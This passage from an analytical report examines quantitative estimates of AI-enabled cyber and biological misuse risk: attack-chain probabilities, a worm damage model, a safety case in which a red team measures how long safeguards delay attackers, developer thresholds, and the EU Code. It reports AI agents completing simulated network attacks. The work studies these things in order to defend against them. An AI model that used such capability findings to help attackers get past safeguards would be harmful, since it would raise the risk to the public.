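Dependence between stages, which Anterola and colleagues neglect, could explain it. In a chain of five stages, each with an average success rate of 0.61, the chance of completing all five is 0.084 if the stages are independent, but 0.61 if the runs that pass one stage also pass all the others.

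Retries could have a similar effect. An AI agent on a test network can often repeat a step after a failure, but an estimator may have pictured a single try. With two independent tries at each of the five stages, the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.084 to 0.44, and with three, to 0.74. If every failure sent the agent back to the start, it would need between ten and eleven complete attempts to reach 0.60.

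The test network is also undefended. If a real attack with the same steps succeeded 60% of the time when undefended, defenders would have to stop 86% of the otherwise successful attempts to reduce the rate to 8.4%. A 6% chance of being stopped at each of the 32 steps would be enough. The tests also use a fixed route into the network, so the measured rate doesn't reflect how hard it is to find one.

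Finally, the stage probabilities may be wrong. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative values that they chose themselves. In a ten-stage chain, overall probabilities of 0.084 and 0.60 correspond to average stage probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.95, which few experts could reliably tell apart.

A count of how many runs reached each stage would help to separate the explanations. Suppose that out of ten runs, nine pass the first stage, eight of those pass the second, and six of those pass the third and last. The product of the conditional rates is

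$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{6}{8} = \frac{6}{10}$$

which is exactly the measured success rate. This will always happen when the stage rates and the overall rate come from the same runs. The multiplication itself therefore can't cause a discrepancy. The gap must come from stage probabilities that are inaccurate, are not conditional on earlier success, or describe a different situation from the test.

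Researchers could then add defenders to the simulated network and measure how much the success rate falls. Until they do, 0.60 is the better estimate of an AI agent's success rate on that network, but it is probably too high for a defended company. The lower figure might be closer for real attacks, but the test gives no evidence of this. An analyst who needs a single probability would do better to start with the measured rate and reduce it for defences, because that leaves fewer numbers to guess.

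### A model of computer worms

The ransomware model adds up many attacks of moderate size. Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, instead estimate the risk of a few enormous ones. They model only computer worms (programs that spread between machines by themselves) that destroy, corrupt or lock data.

Halstead and Righetti put the cost of two such worms from 2017 at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. They think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours.

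Both worms used leaked software exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both appeared within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that developing such "elite exploits" is the main obstacle and that the remaining work is much easier. The experts and superforecasters they surveyed broadly agreed. In attack-chain terms, one stage is far harder than the others, so help with it could greatly increase the number of capable attackers.

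Their risk model has three parts: how many actors of each type could release a worm, how willing they are to do it, and how much damage it would cause. They compare a baseline, in which AI doesn't improve further, with a scenario in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In both cases, they assume by default that anyone can download the AI models and use them without safeguards.

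Even if that 25% were measured precisely, we still wouldn't know how many of the capable hackers would be willing to attack. With 10,000 such hackers (an invented number), 2,500 would become capable. If one in 10,000 of those released a worm each year, there would be an attack every four years on average, but if one in 100,000 did, there would be one every 40 years. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder, which is some evidence that many people would be willing.

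According to the risk model, the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. Halstead and Righetti also asked the survey participants to estimate the overall risk directly. Their median estimate of the probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage from all worm attacks that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

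The direct estimates are probably higher than the model's. For example, if a two- to fivefold increase brought total expected damage to $20 billion, the added damage would be $10 billion to $16 billion. The difference could be partly because the model counts only the first major attack, while the direct estimates include later ones. Rare but very large attacks also strongly affect both figures. Raising the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 5% to 15% adds $1 billion to expected damage, and raising the chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 3% adds $2 billion.

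Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026, and only 17 to 21 people took part in each round. The participants had read an earlier version of the report, so their agreement with it about the size of the risk is weak evidence that its estimate is right. They disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable moderately skilled attackers are.

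More than 20 people reviewed the report or discussed it with its authors, and an anonymous peer reviewer also commented on it. Some of the same people worked on the SaferAI models. For example, Omer Nevo co-authored the SaferAI study and advised on the worm report, and Halstead reviewed the SaferAI study. Few people are experts in both AI and cyber attacks, so this overlap is hard to avoid, but it means similar conclusions from the two projects would not be fully independent.

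Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as order-of-magnitude guides and say the evidence for many inputs is fragmentary. The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Claude Mythos appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They do not think AI has reached the threshold, because nobody has publicly released such a system without strong safeguards, but they cannot easily rule out that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

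## How the estimates are used in safety decisions

Developers and governments can use attack-chain estimates to rank safeguards, compare an AI system with and without its safeguards, check a risk against a fixed limit, and decide what to research next. How accurate an estimate has to be for each use depends largely on which errors cancel. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards but useless for showing that a risk is below a legal limit.

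### Which errors cancel

Suppose safeguards lower the chance that an attempt succeeds from $p_1$ to $p_2$, while the number of attempts $N$ and the harm per success $H$ stay the same. The ratio of the risks and the harm averted are

$$\frac{N p_2 H}{N p_1 H} = \frac{p_2}{p_1}, \qquad N p_1 H - N p_2 H = N H (p_1 - p_2)$$

$N$ and $H$ cancel in the ratio. A modeller who assumes ten attempts a year when there is only one will still get the percentage reduction right, but will overstate the deaths averted tenfold. If the safeguards also deter some attackers from trying, $N$ differs between the two cases and no longer cancels.

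Errors in the estimated attempt rates also don't change the ranking of safeguards that all act on the same type of attack, but they can change it when the safeguards act on different types. Suppose safeguard A would halve the 100 deaths expected each year from one type of attack, and safeguard B would prevent 90% of the 40 expected from another. A prevents 50 deaths and B prevents 36. But if A's type of attack is half as common as estimated, A prevents only 25 and ranks below B.

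Errors in an estimate don't cancel when someone compares it with a fixed limit, so the accuracy needed depends on how far apart the two are. If the limit is 1,000 times the estimate, a 50-fold error doesn't matter. If the limit is only three times the estimate, an attack-chain model will rarely be accurate enough to show whether the risk is below it. For setting research priorities, ranges that reflect the actual uncertainty matter more than accurate central values, because research is most useful on inputs whose plausible values lead to different decisions.

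### A safety case based on attackers' time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer, which has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

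Their uplift model measures help and hindrance in time. The assistant saves attackers time, and the safeguards cost them time. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year $a$, the damage per success $D$, the distribution $f(t)$ of the time $t$ that attackers invest, and the probability of success $p(t)$ for each amount of time. The expected harm per year is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

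The developer calculates $R$ with no assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift.

To get the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer pays a red team, people who test the safeguards by trying to defeat them, and records how long they take. If an attacker makes $Q$ useful requests per unit of time when nothing stands in the way, and the safeguards add a delay of $E(r)$ to the first $r$ requests, then

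$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

where "pre" means the assistant without safeguards and "post" the assistant with them. In other words, the attacker gets equally far but takes longer.

In this invented example, attackers make two attempts a year, a success kills 100,000 people, and the safeguards double the time every step takes. An attacker who spends four months with the safeguarded assistant therefore gets only as far as they would have in two months without the safeguards.

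| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 1.72% | 0.61% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 260 | 3,440 | 1,220 |

The assistant adds 3,180 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 960 with them, so the safeguards remove 70% of the uplift. If there is only one attempt every five years, the safeguards still remove 70%, but the uplift with them falls to 96 expected deaths a year. A developer with a limit of 500 expected deaths a year would have to withhold the assistant on the original estimate but could release it on the corrected one.

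The 70% reduction also doesn't depend much on how persistent attackers are. If 20% of them last a year and 50% only a month, the uplift with safeguards rises to 1,550 deaths, but the safeguards still remove 69% of the uplift that would occur without them.

The model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long things take, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts looks hardest to defend. If the assistant's existence raised attempts from two a year to three, the uplift with safeguards in the example would be 1,570 deaths instead of 960.

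Clymer and colleagues also use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The simulation starts attempts at random times, removes the safeguards on a chosen date, and tracks how many attempts succeed afterwards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer who had promised to fix problems within one month would have time to act. The delay exists because novices need months to finish an attempt. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for harms that someone could cause in a few days.

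The only evidence in the example that the experts' inputs are conservative is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the example a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Choosing cautious values throughout also inflates the estimate, and they warn that developers could end up "crying wolf". Setting each of five multiplied inputs at twice its likely value, for instance, makes the estimate 32 times too high.

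### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The developer in the safety case uses a risk threshold, which is a limit on expected harm. Real developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, because they can test a model's capabilities but can't observe the rate of catastrophic attacks.

An attack-chain model can connect a limit on risk to a capability threshold. Suppose a government won't accept an AI model that adds more than 1 in 2,000 to the yearly probability of a successful attack. With one attempt every two years and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, an AI model reaches that limit when it doubles the chance of success. With five attempts a year at the same odds per attempt, it reaches the limit when it raises the chance by 10%. The right capability threshold therefore depends on the attempt rate.

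Anterola and colleagues collected the threshold wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were using in April 2026. For biological weapons, OpenAI's lower threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold is that a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Google DeepMind uses the language of risk, "additional expected harm at severe scale". None of these thresholds includes a probability of attack or an expected number of deaths.

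System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, compare test results with these thresholds. In one Anthropic trial, for example, the group using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on written protocols as the comparison group, just short of the company's preset threshold of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that such trials are small and that the ratios come without confidence intervals. A score 1.97 times as high also doesn't mean that the risk is 1.97 times as high.

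In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic admitted that the wording of its thresholds was a problem. Under a literal reading, it wrote, "many models already" give significant help towards novel weapons. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because that reading doesn't match the risk the policy is about, and it expected to revise the text. People who agree on every test result could still interpret "significantly" differently.

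Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds specify severity but not probability. California penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer with a lenient framework can comply easily.

### The lone-attacker estimate and OpenAI's definition of severe harm

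In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, in Righetti's model of lone biological attackers, expected deaths rise by about 12,000 a year using his medians, or about 50,000 using the approximate means, if AI crosses both of his hypothetical thresholds.

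Both figures are in the thousands. In dollars, only the mean clearly reaches "hundreds of billions", and only if the value of lost lives counts as economic damage. The median estimates of Righetti's reviewers imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or roughly $50 billion.

This comparison treats the definition as a limit on expected harm per year. If the definition instead refers to the size of a single event, every epidemic in the model meets it, since each kills more than 10,000 people. The relevant output is then the yearly probability, which rises from about 0.15% to 1%. OpenAI's definition contains no probability, so it gives no basis for judging whether that rise is acceptable.

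### The Berkeley proposal for cyber thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed putting probabilities into cyber thresholds. They reviewed the main developers' thresholds and found that most draw a yes-or-no line at some capability. Many use undefined words such as "meaningful" and don't specify the baseline for comparison or whether the user is a novice or an expert. A few contained numbers. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity but later removed it.

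Jackson and colleagues want analysts to break each threshold into measurable variables and link them in a Bayesian network, as in SaferAI's cyber models. The last variable would be the state of the risk, from "Low" to "Intolerable", and new evidence would update its probabilities. For example, a 10% chance that the risk is intolerable would rise to 31% if an AI model produced a test result that is four times as likely when the risk is intolerable as when it isn't.

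The proposal sets no numerical threshold, so someone still has to decide what probability should stop a release. Jackson and colleagues call the definition of "intolerable" a societal question rather than a statistical one. Their example network covers only phishing and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is several steps before any harm.

They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation typically needs established historical data. That contrast seems overstated, because a network also needs a probability for every variable, and where data are missing, those probabilities come from the same experts who would supply a simulation's inputs. SaferAI's models use both methods. Networks do offer a clear way to update an estimate. They can also be tested in a way that suits cyber crime well, by giving the network the evidence available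 before a recent incident and checking whether it would have predicted the incident.

### The harmonised thresholds of July 2026

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For cyber attacks, they start with $500 billion a year in worldwide damage without AI and divide it among ten types of attack. They then estimate how many more attacks a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would enable, and how often those attacks would succeed. This table shows the added harm in billions of dollars a year, for different forms of release and different totals for the damage without AI.

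| Who can use the model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1,000 billion baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, with a copy of their own | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The same, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The error in the baseline cancels from the ratios. In every column, letting people have their own copies doubles the harm and adding filters cuts it by about 42%. But Anterola and colleagues chose the factor of two and the effect of the filters without measurements, so the ratios are still almost entirely guesses.

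Public access puts the estimated damage far above a fixed limit of $1 billion, whichever baseline is right. To get below the limit, safeguards would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows, though this figure ranges from 0.7% to 7% depending on the baseline. Restricting the model to vetted customers appears to achieve this, but that result depends on assumptions about how well vetting works that nobody has measured, so Anterola and colleagues treat the figure as a target for auditors to test. The $1 billion in California's law also applies to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small losses.

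The dollar estimate is a poor way to tell dangerous models from safer ones. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion estimate comes from common attacks such as phishing. By the same method, a model that could never complete the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, which means that much weaker models would also have failed the $1 billion test. Nobody could check the dollar estimate against real losses either, because the estimate of worldwide damage is uncertain by a factor of ten.

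Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a capability threshold, which they say doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 completed it. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six.

One rule, meant to keep the result from depending on a single lucky run, requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. The rule fails because, with the specified type of interval (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring two successes, or a lower end above 1%, would give some protection.

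For biological attacks, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a threshold now. They suggest a later threshold based on Monte Carlo simulation. It would be met if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift in the chance of success exceeded a preset ratio, such as 2, and the uplift came from the stages that depend on physical obstacles or hands-on skill.

Using a high percentile makes the threshold cautious, but overconfident estimates can then keep an AI model below it. Suppose experts' estimates give a lognormal uplift with a median of 1.2 and a 90% interval from 0.6 to 2.4. The 90th percentile is 2.06, so the AI model crosses the threshold. If the experts give the same median but an interval from 0.8 to 1.8, the 90th percentile is 1.65 and the AI model stays below the threshold.

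Anterola and colleagues have not yet run a Monte Carlo simulation for either type of attack. All their cyber figures are single values.

### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to a framework for keeping their models' systemic risks acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also recognise, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and should use risk modelling to help design their tests.

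This goes further than a capability threshold, but the Code allows estimates in words as well as numbers, so a developer can comply without building a quantified attack chain or running a simulation. According to the AI testing organisation METR (2025), the Code requires the framework itself to include only a "high-level description" of how the developer assesses and reduces risks. The requirement could become stricter if regulators came to regard quantified models as the state of the art.

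Signing the Code of Practice is optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules.

### Convenient inputs and audits

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose inputs that make it look safe, and those inputs can all be plausible. If the developer sets each of six multiplied inputs 20% below its best estimate, the estimated risk falls by about three quarters, and a reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time may not object to any of them. The output can also look more precise than it is. Anterola and colleagues report a total of $67.90 billion, although they call their parameters illustrative and base their strong claims only on the finding that public access exceeds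 $1 billion.

Defenders of quantified models reply that outsiders can audit stated inputs but can't audit a phrase like "significantly help", which is at least as easy to interpret to one's advantage. This seems right, but only some inputs can be audited. An auditor could measure how often a developer's identity checks accept a false customer or its monitoring misses a harmful request, but not how many people will attempt a catastrophic attack next year. Audits are therefore most useful for comparing a system with and without safeguards, and least useful for checking a risk estimate against a fixed limit.

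Auditors also need access and the power to demand it. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can compel companies to meet a shared threshold. Incentives matter too, so in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays its red team well for defeating the safeguards and makes sure that no member owns shares in the company. The developer could apply the same principle to the model by having outsiders choose its inputs and by fixing the limit and the reported percentile before anyone sees the test results.

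### What a published estimate should disclose

Readers can judge an estimate only if they can see which parts of it are evidence. At a minimum, the analyst should publish:

- **The source of each input.** Readers need to know whether someone measured it, experts estimated it, or the analyst chose it. Anterola and colleagues do this in a table that also lists the evidence needed to replace each guess. They disclose, too, that they adjusted the damage from their ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, so these are not ten independent findings.
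- **The shape of each distribution.** This includes the confidence level of each range and whether the headline figure is a mean or a median.
- **The correlations.** The analyst should state which inputs share a draw and how the result changes if they don't.
- **Results from rival structures.** Anterola and colleagues publish both of their success rates for the network attack, although one is seven times the other, and describe the gap as an open question.
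- **The date of the AI evidence.** An April 2026 report credited Mythos Preview with three complete attacks in ten runs, and a later evaluation with six. Success also rises with the computing budget, so the analyst should give the budget, the version of the model and whether its safeguards were on.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing its safeguards for as long as people can use the assistant, and recalculate the risk as the results change, so that the estimate stays current.
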